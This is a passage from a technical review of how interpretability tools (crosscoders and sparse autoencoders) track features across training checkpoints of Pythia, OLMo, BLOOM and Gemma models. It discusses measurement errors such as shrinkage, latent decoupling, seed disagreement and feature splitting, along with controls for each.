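In their main experiments, Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Twenty of these checkpoints come before step 10,000, and the other twelve are spread between steps 14,000 and 143,000. The training data was 800 million tokens from web text and other sources, and the crosscoders had up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger.

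They changed the basic design in two ways. First, a latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold, so a latent can be active on a token at one checkpoint and not at another. Second, the penalty levels off for large values, so a strong activation is penalized barely more than a moderate one, while latents that are active very often receive an extra penalty. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents.

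Most latents followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present at step 0, dropped sharply around step 128, recovered and then gradually decayed. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Some formed abruptly and others slowly, and a few appeared only late in training. In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start. This fits Heap and colleagues' account, in which even a random network gives each token a fixed starting vector.

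Ge and colleagues don't explain the dip near step 128, and the later decay may partly reflect the growth of everything else in the activation. Results about early features can also depend on a few checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* trained a crosscoder on the weights of Pythia-1B's readout, the matrix that converts the last activation into a score for each token. With all 32 checkpoints, 24% of the crosscoder's features peaked early and then decayed. With only the checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%.

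Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most emergent features were long-lived, exceeding this threshold at more than 60% of checkpoints. However, the checkpoints are so unevenly spaced that this percentage can differ greatly from the share of training during which a feature exists. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. One that forms at step 14,000 and survives to the end is present at 12, or 38%, although it exists for 90% of training. The threshold is also a problem because the height of a norm curve is arbitrary. The latent with norms of 0.2 and 0.4 would have a lifetime of one checkpoint, while the equivalent latent with norms of 0.4 and 0.8 would have a lifetime of two.

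A feature's decoder vectors from before and after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. They kept turning afterwards, but more slowly, and the final direction still resembled the one from just after step 1,000. Much of the apparent turn around step 1,000 may reflect features first acquiring a direction, because the measurement covers emergent features, which are barely present before then. A decoder vector of almost no length has no meaningful direction, and two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

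In rare cases the crosscoder split one concept between several latents. Three latents in the largest dictionary responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries had more of these latents, but nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one. Anyone following a single latent would see it appear suddenly and then disappear, even though the concept was still present. Ge and colleagues suggest that the feature's activity changed slightly during training, but enough for a large dictionary to use a new latent.

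The two patterns recurred in two further training runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds, with a different text collection, and with 16 checkpoints instead of 32. The Stanford GPT-2 model also had features that began to form around step 1,000, so the timing is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the study of feature histories still relies mostly on the Pythia family. They could not repeat it on OLMo or the multilingual model BLOOM because neither had early enough checkpoints.

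### Complexity and time of emergence

If training builds complex features out of simpler ones, complex features should appear later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002) with the time when each feature's decoder norm peaked. The relation is probably real but weak, since complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing.

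They also used fixed rules to find three well-known kinds of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which are active after a particular token whatever the current token is, mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features help continue repeated patterns. For example, if a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", they are active on the second "A" and help predict "B". Induction features and the third kind, features tied to a specific context, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

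This order makes sense because the attention mechanism behind induction needs information about previous tokens. But the induction features appeared surprisingly late. *Learning to Read Out* cites earlier work in which the mechanism formed 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models, which would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. The mechanism may form well before the more specialised features that use it, though this comparison is across different models and measures.

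### Features behind subject-verb agreement

A norm curve doesn't show whether a feature affects what the model writes. Ge and colleagues looked into this with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with the nearer noun "desk". They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject has the other number, and estimated every latent's contribution to the choice of verb as

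$$\mathrm{attr}_{i,c} = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered sentence and $m$ measures the model's preference between the two verb forms. The first factor is how much the latent's activation changes between the sentences, and the second is how strongly the preference responds to that latent. Since this response can vary, they averaged it over ten points between the two inputs, a method called integrated gradients.

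In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns formed first. A latent that marks compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk" formed later, followed by two that mark the end of such a phrase, one more accurately than the other. The phrase latent and the two end-of-phrase latents each made the largest contribution at different points in training. Measuring only the model's accuracy on the task would not show that it had changed how it identifies the subject.

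They then ablated the latents with the highest average contribution over all checkpoints. Removing a few tens of them disrupted agreement, and keeping only a few tens restored most of it. Random latents had far less effect. At least some of these latents are therefore strong candidates for learned features, though ablating them as a group doesn't test each one.

The result was weaker on another task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents damaged performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. Ge and colleagues write in the main text that the method can disrupt or restore performance on every task, which this result contradicts. They suggest that the task also requires features that don't distinguish between the two names, and they acknowledge that all their tasks are simple.

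### From word statistics to features

The training loss falls fastest in the first thousand steps, when hardly any emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the network first learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and only then starts to form features. They compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies in 10 million tokens, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence soon became small for single tokens and for pairs. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that predicts from these frequencies alone.

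They also measured how much of the activation space the features take up. The dimensionality of latent $i$ at a checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the latent itself. A latent at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. Two latents of equal length that point the same way, and at right angles to the rest, each have $D_i = 1/2$, so together they take up one dimension. Adding up $D_i$ for all latents gives the number of dimensions that the dictionary fills.

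This total fell and then rose again around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. In the larger model it followed the same pattern but stayed lower, probably because the dictionary was small relative to the model. Ge and colleagues conclude that the network compresses its initialisation features to make room for emergent ones.

The frequency measurements agree with the earlier finding, recounted by van der Wal and colleagues, that language models first predict words from their overall frequency. The claim that no features form before step 1,000 is harder to establish with a crosscoder. A structure that exists at only one or two of 32 checkpoints contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so giving it a latent reduces that error only slightly. The dictionary may therefore be missing some transient structure from the first thousand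 steps.

The training schedule could also have caused the change. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, close to when features begin to emerge, and other seeds with the same schedule would show the same coincidence. *Learning to Read Out* halved this warm-up period in a 31-million-parameter model, and the readout's features still peaked at the same checkpoint. This is evidence against the schedule as the cause, but it comes from a single run of a small model and concerns a different part of the network.

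### Relative indirect effect

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) centre their method on causal effect. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject.

They first chose the checkpoints by plotting each model's accuracy on the agreement task alongside the cosine similarity between its middle-layer activations at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). In OLMo and BLOOM, activations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, so they also included checkpoints from that later period.

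They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. For each latent, they wanted to know the indirect effect, which is how much ablating it changes the model's preference for the wrong verb:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong}\mid x) - \log p(\text{correct}\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = m(x)_{\text{ablated}} - m(x)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.1. If ablating a latent changes these to 0.3 and 0.15, $m$ rises from −1.39 to −0.69, and the latent's indirect effect is about 0.7. A positive effect means that the latent helped the model choose correctly. Ablating thousands of latents one by one would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients. They then divided the size of each estimate by the total over the checkpoints:

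$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,c} = \frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{i,c'}|}$$

For three checkpoints, this relative indirect effect consists of three shares that add up to 1. Some latents from the Pythia triplet have very different histories from one another.

| Latent | Active on | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
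| 1067 | The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3852 | "man", usually the singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latent 1067 gradually lost influence. Latent 10523 had little effect at first, its largest effect at 4 billion tokens and less than half of that at the end. Latent 3852 had a clear effect at the first checkpoint, almost none at 4 billion tokens and nearly its original effect at the last checkpoint. Latent 3852 can't be transient or vestigial, since it affects the finished model's output, but an analyst who had stopped at 4 billion tokens would probably have concluded that it had lost its function.

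The shares don't show the size or sign of the effects. Effects of 0.052, 0.001 and 0.046 would give the same list as effects ten times as large. Because the formula discards signs, the list would also look the same if latent 3852 had improved the model's performance at first and worsened it at the end. A share of 0.00 may not mean there was no effect, because Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero.

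Their pairwise crosscoders offer a partial check on latent 3852. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a latent for words beginning with "man" has only 0.10 of its effect at the later checkpoint, which supports the decline. None of the highest-effect latents they list for 4 and 286 billion tokens has a label that mentions "man", so the evidence for the return comes from the triplet alone. The triplet includes only three checkpoints, so the effect could have returned at any point between 4 and 286 billion tokens, an interval that covers almost 99% of the run. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

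### Findings on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

In Pythia, the latents with the largest effects at first detected particular tokens, while those with the largest effects later in training detected broader grammatical categories, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. The most influential latents at 4 billion tokens were often still influential at the end of training. But many others mattered at only one of these two checkpoints, although the model performed about equally well at both.

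The crosscoder reconstructs the final Pythia checkpoint less well than the earlier ones. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. Bayazit and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the early checkpoints' high original loss, which left less room for an increase. The final model may still have features that the dictionary doesn't capture.

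OLMo developed in a similar way over a longer period, with more abstract latents still becoming important between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Some simple latents, such as line-break detectors, also mattered to the end. The published lists don't fit the move from simple to abstract perfectly, and the same kind of feature can evidently come early in one model and late in another. In Pythia, a latent for nouns formed from verbs has 0.82 of its effect at the last checkpoint, but a similar latent in OLMo affects only the earliest checkpoint in its triplet.

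Bayazit and colleagues used BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, to test whether features become shared between languages. They found separate detectors for single languages at 6 billion tokens and more shared ones later, such as a latent for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Related languages had slightly fewer top latents in common at 55 billion tokens, but many more at 341 billion. Hindi shared less, and most of its overlap came from punctuation. It made up only 2% of the training data, and its verbs have more complicated agreement rules.

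The evidence that languages came to share grammar is weaker than the overlap between the English and French lists suggests. At least seven of the latents listed as specific to the last checkpoint appear in both lists, but two of these respond to punctuation or brackets and the other five have no interpretation. A latent for plural nouns in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi, is also an exception, because it had 0.83 of its effect at the first checkpoint and 0.03 at the last. People labelled the latents by reading the passages where each was most active, which Bayazit and colleagues note is partly subjective.

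### When presence and effect disagree

Decoder norm and indirect effect are related, because a latent can change the output only through what it adds to the activation. For a single input, the size of the effect is roughly

$$|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}| \approx f_i\,\|d_{i,c}\|\,|s_{i,c}|$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is how steeply the model's preference changes along the latent's direction at checkpoint $c$. Decoder norm covers only one of these factors. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a norm of 0.5 at two checkpoints, but $s$ is 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. The relative decoder norm is 0.5, so the feature looks equally present at both. Its effects are 0.1 and 0.9, which give a relative indirect effect of 0.9 at the second checkpoint. The feature stayed the same, and the layers above it began to use it.

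Bayazit and colleagues tested both measures against real ablations. For each of four agreement tasks and each pair of checkpoints, they ablated the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the actual ratio of effects at the two checkpoints. The table shows these correlations averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
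|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B | 4 and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B | 4 and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B | 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

The estimated effects usually tracked the real ratios better than decoder norm did, as one would expect, since they approximate the ablations. In one Pythia task, relative indirect effect had a correlation of 0.934 with the real ratios, compared with only 0.316 for decoder norm. Each correlation is based on few latents, so a single low value is uncertain, and decoder norm did slightly better for one of the OLMo pairs. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that gradient estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. The test covers only latents with large estimated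 effects, so it can't reveal an important latent that the estimate missed.

A real ablation can also be misleading, at least early in training. *Learning to Read Out* found that by step 512 of training Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B showed the same gap. The probe read the last activation before the readout, so the information had come through every layer, but the readout did not yet express it. Ablating a feature for plural subjects at that point might change the choice of verb very little, even if the feature was already well formed.

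Step 512 is also the earliest checkpoint in the Pythia triplet. Latent 10523, for plural nouns that refer to people, has a 0.02 share of its effect there and a 0.68 share at step 2,000. It may have formed between these steps, or it may have existed at step 512 before the rest of the network could use it. Its decoder norms and a probe on the activations at step 512 would help distinguish these explanations, but the published list includes only the shares of its effect.

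## Errors that the measuring tools introduce

A crosscoder can give a latent a decoder norm of zero at a checkpoint where the network has the feature. Someone reading the norm curve would then record a false birth. Separately trained SAEs and the choice of checkpoints can also produce false births and deaths. Most of these errors have a known cause, which suggests a control that would catch them.

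### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a version fine-tuned for conversation. They traced two errors to the L1 penalty in the basic crosscoder loss. This term penalizes each latent in proportion to its activation times its decoder norms.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on "black", and the feature's true vector has length 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one. The feature then contributes a vector of length 0.8 to the early activation and 2 to the late one. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 2, a correct early decoder vector adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the penalty. A decoder vector of zero adds only the squared error, 0.8² = 0.64, so training pushes it to zero. In this simple case, a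 true contribution of length $C$ ends up with length

$$c = \max\left(C - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The late contribution shrinks from 2 to 1, which still leaves a clear feature, but the early one drops to 0. A feature that grew by a factor of 2.5 therefore seems to have been absent early on.

The other error, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that hasn't changed. Suppose the vector for "black" has length 1 at both checkpoints. A single shared latent with an activation of 2 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty before weighting. The crosscoder could also use two latents, one with a decoder vector only at the early checkpoint and the other with one only at the late checkpoint. This gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty, 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, so the loss doesn't favour the single latent. If the crosscoder uses two, an analyst would report that one feature for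 "black" disappeared and another formed.

Some decoupled pairs reflect a real difference. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a latent specific to the chat model pointed almost the same way as one specific to the base model (a cosine above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. The two models probably encode these concepts in the same way but use them on different text, so only the use is new.

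### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes the decoder vector from the model where the latent seems to exist and asks how much of that vector is present in the other model's activations. For two checkpoints, the best-fitting scale at checkpoint $c$ is

$$\beta_{i,c} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \|\beta f_i(x)\,d_{i,\mathrm{late}} - h_c(x)\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,\langle d_{i,\mathrm{late}},\, h_c(x)\rangle}{\|d_{i,\mathrm{late}}\|^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

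and the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_{i,\mathrm{early}}/\beta_{i,\mathrm{late}}$ is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that is equally present at both. If the latent is simply on or off, $\beta$ is the feature's strength multiplied by the probability that the feature is present when the latent is active.

Two further ratios distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio replaces $h_c(x)$ with what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, because the early activations contain the feature but no other latent accounts for it. The reconstruction ratio replaces $h_c(x)$ with the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio for a latent with no early decoder vector indicates decoupling, because other latents must be representing the feature in the early activations. The ratios for the feature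 "black" are as follows:

| Case | Early norm in the crosscoder | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature really absent early on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One shared latent, equally strong at both | Same as late norm | 1 | 1 |

The first three cases look identical on a norm curve.

Minder and colleagues then compared the L1 crosscoder with one trained using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, here about 100 per token, instead of penalising decoder norms. Without the penalty, nothing shrinks a weak decoder vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents would take up two of the limited places where one would do. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and used the same middle layer. In the table, a latent counts as chat-only if its norm in the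 base model is at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model.

| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents by decoder norm | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false according to latent scaling ($\nu$ above 0.6) | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents that pass a strict latent-scaling cut-off of 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Two thirds of the apparently new features in the L1 crosscoder were therefore substantially present in the base model. The 301 latents in the last row include some outside the group of 134, so decoder norm also missed some latents that are largely specific to the chat model. In four other pairs of models, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the apparently new latents were false with L1, and at most 13.4% with BatchTopK. The highest figure came from a model with extra training in reasoning, where 58 of 59 were false.

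An intervention supported the distinction. The researchers added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by decoder norm did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling did identify those that closed more of the gap.

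BatchTopK also has a bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it favours a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models, 1.2 in total, over a specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. With 32 checkpoints, a shared latent would need to lower the error by only 0.04 at each to beat that specific latent. Transient structure is by definition specific to a few checkpoints, so the dictionary could easily leave it out. The researchers also tried selecting latents separately for each model, which produced more model-specific latents, but more of them were decoupled.

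### From chat models to pretraining checkpoints

These numbers don't transfer directly to pretraining, because Minder and colleagues tested only pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, and the loss differs between crosscoders. Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder on 32 Pythia checkpoints with a penalty that levels off for strong activations but still acts on weak ones, so complete shrinkage remains possible, especially around when a feature first appears. Whether decoupling still adds no penalty depends on the penalty's exact form. One shared latent and two specific ones still incur the same penalty if it levels off separately at each checkpoint, but the shared latent incurs less if it levels off only for the sum over checkpoints.

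Ge and colleagues' probe results suggest that neither error dominates their findings. If a feature were shrunken or decoupled, a probe could easily read it from the activations at a checkpoint where its decoder norm is near zero. Their probes generally did badly where the norm was low. But this holds only on average, and the three latents that took turns representing repeated text look much like decoupling spread over training. A claim about when a particular feature first formed therefore needs its own check.

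Latent scaling needs a change before it can check such a claim. It tests for the late decoder vector in the early activations, which makes sense for a chat model because 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9 between their two vectors. During pretraining, a feature's direction can rotate by almost 90 degrees while the feature keeps responding to the same words. Its late vector would then be missing from the early activations, and latent scaling would wrongly confirm that the feature formed later. An analyst can avoid this by fitting a new vector at the early checkpoint instead of only scaling the late one, or by training a probe there.

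Neither method can distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. In pretraining, it would affect cases like the latent for "firm", which SAE-Track followed as it went from responding to any use of the word to responding only when it means a company.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues obtained the fluent descriptions for an untrained network while comparing the trained Pythia models with the saved step-0 weights and with two versions of the final model that had redrawn weights. One of those two versions kept the trained vectors for the input tokens. As a further control, they gave the trained network fresh noise as its starting vectors.

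For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The researchers also measured how well each SAE reconstructed the activations. In the larger models, both the description scores and the reconstruction quality differed little between the trained and random networks.

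The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did, notably in the total size of the latents' activations. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because redrawing kept the scale of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from the scale at initialisation. If so, some of the change after step 0 is a change in the scale of the weights. A latent that is missing at step 0 but present in the redrawn network is poor evidence of learning, so tracing a feature's history requires both baselines.

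The trained network differed in that latents in its later layers were less tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this as the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. Entropy was also high in the noise control, where the latents had no consistent meaning, so high entropy alone doesn't show learning. Only the trained network's later layers combined high entropy with accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary, and it can't identify a learned feature that responds to a single word.

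The usual scores do sometimes differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Description scores also differed between trained and random networks in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer language models. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already has a sparse structure that corresponds to meaning, while in chess a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare.

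### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9% of the directions.

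In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE with this bias could make an existing feature look newly born when it had only become active often enough for the SAE to find it. Good reconstruction at both checkpoints would not reveal the mistake.

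Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, with some parts of the SAEs held at or near random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and a frozen encoder keeps its random rule for when each latent is active. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. At an average of 160 active latents, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. Descriptions of latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

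Soft-frozen latents can still learn, so the soft-frozen result is less alarming than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that direction, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and most of their scores were clearly lower than the trained SAE's. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained SAE about 0.72 to 0.74. But on a test of whether one latent can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the frozen decoder equalled the trained SAE in one setting, at 0.70. This can happen because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

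Korznikov and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, and they did not test crosscoders. But they also observed that the decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs tend to stay near their random starting values, which matters for tracking. Suppose an analyst trains an SAE at every checkpoint from the same random seed, and each decoder vector keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value. Two latents with the same index at different checkpoints would then have a cosine of about 0.64, even if they had moved in unrelated directions. Matching by decoder cosine could count them as one persistent feature, although the resemblance came from the seed.

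One group matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### Disagreement between SAEs

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different random seeds can make stable features look new. For their main comparison, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this condition. If the two SAEs had been trained on different checkpoints, an analyst could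 have reported that 58% of the features had disappeared and as many new ones had formed, even if the network had not changed between them.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, yet its cosine similarity with its nearest partner in another SAE was about 0.10. So an unmatched latent isn't necessarily noise, and a sensible description doesn't show that the network learned the feature when the latent first appeared.

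Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, so false births probably affect rare features most. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. This complicates the choice of method, because Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK to avoid the errors that L1 causes in crosscoders, and TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. More data may not solve the problem either, since the full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the claim that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

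A simple control is to train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds on each checkpoint. Suppose SAEs from the same checkpoint share 42% of their latents and SAEs from different checkpoints share 35%. The second figure is 83% of the first, so the network may have kept about 83% of the features that this method can find reliably, rather than the 35% suggested by the raw match rate. The correction is rough because persistent features may also be the easiest to find twice. The analyst also has to measure both rates with the same matching rule.

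### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfectly reproducible SAE may divide a concept differently from one checkpoint to the next. Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents replace one general latent, as often happens in a larger dictionary. Suppose an early SAE has a latent for punctuation and a later one has separate latents for commas and full stops, each active on half of the same tokens. For rare features with equal activations, the correlation between the general latent and each of $k$ equal parts is about

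$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If the punctuation latent splits into two equal parts, each part's correlation with the original is about 0.71. One-to-one matching with a cut-off of 0.5 would pair the original with one part and record the other as a new feature. If it splits into four, each correlation falls just below 0.5, and the same network appears to have lost one feature and gained four. A many-to-one comparison would catch this, because the later latents together are active on the same tokens as the original.

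Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains. In an example that Paulo and Belrose base on work by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE has one latent for words that start with "L" and another for "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the decoder vector for "lion" also includes the direction for "starts with L". The general latent then stops being active on "lion", although the network still represents the first letter.

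If a latent for a specific word such as "lion" absorbs part of the general latent for "starts with L" between two checkpoints, the "L" feature seems to have narrowed. If many specific latents absorb parts of it, the feature may seem to have died. Ablation could also mislead an analyst into concluding that the feature is vestigial, because removing the general latent at the later checkpoint leaves information about the first letter of "lion" in place. Analysts can check for this error by training a probe for the property itself, such as the first letter, at every checkpoint and repeating the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes.

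Stecher and colleagues looked for absorption among their persistent features in Pythia-160M. They compared the top eight tokens of the two features in each linked pair and found that fewer than half matched in 99.6% of pairs. They read this as evidence that the links are not the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption. But their method links two features only if the broader one is active on many of the narrower one's tokens, and a fully absorbed feature fails that condition. The test therefore provides little evidence about absorption outside the linked pairs.

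Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, though they caution that the available measure isn't designed for SAEs trained on MLPs.

### Gaps between checkpoints

An analyst is more likely to miss a brief structure when checkpoints are further apart. If a structure lasts 5,000 steps and the analyst samples a checkpoint every 40,000 steps, the chance of catching it is one in eight. Even then, it appears at only one checkpoint, so it is hard to distinguish from a quirk of one SAE. Pythia's full schedule has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the structure would appear in about five of them.

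Wide gaps between checkpoints also make gradual change look sudden. Stecher and colleagues found that layer 11 of Pythia-160M went from 612 active features at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. This looks like a collapse on a graph, but a steady loss of about 14 features every 1,000 steps would give the same two numbers. Over the same interval, active features fell from 731 to 568 in layer 8 and from 952 to 772 in layer 5, and rose from 820 to 916 in layer 2. With only these two checkpoints, there is no way to tell which layer changed first, or whether the changes had a common cause.

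Pythia includes 39 checkpoints between steps 80,000 and 120,000 that can supply the missing evidence. If the drop happened all at once, an analyst could locate it to within 1,000 steps by testing six of them, each time choosing the middle of the interval that still contains the drop. If the decline was gradual, the first few checkpoints tested would show intermediate counts.

Cut-offs can also make a gradual change look sudden, however closely the checkpoints are spaced. With Stecher and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5% of tokens, a feature whose frequency rises slowly from 0.4% to 0.6% goes straight from absent to present. Plotting the frequency itself would show the slow rise.

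Researchers often deliberately space later checkpoints further apart. Xu and colleagues do so because features change more slowly late in training, though they note that more closely spaced checkpoints can make tracking more precise. Wide spacing is reasonable for features that change slowly, but the events in layer 11 came more than halfway through training. The checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues chose suit a study of grammar, but a feature with another function could appear and disappear in the long gaps between them.

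### Errors and controls

| Error | False reading | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | A weak feature is absent, then born | Error ratio, or a probe at the early checkpoint |
| Latent decoupling | One feature dies and another is born | Reconstruction ratio; search for pairs with similar vectors or activity |
| BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents | Transient structure never existed | Separate SAEs at the checkpoints in question |
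| Structure already present in random networks | An initialisation feature is learned | Same analysis at step 0 and with redrawn weights |
| Different SAE seeds | Stable features die or are born | Two or more SAEs per checkpoint |
| Same SAE seed throughout | Unrelated latents are one persistent feature | New seeds; matching by activity |
| Splitting | One feature dies and several are born | Many-to-one matching |
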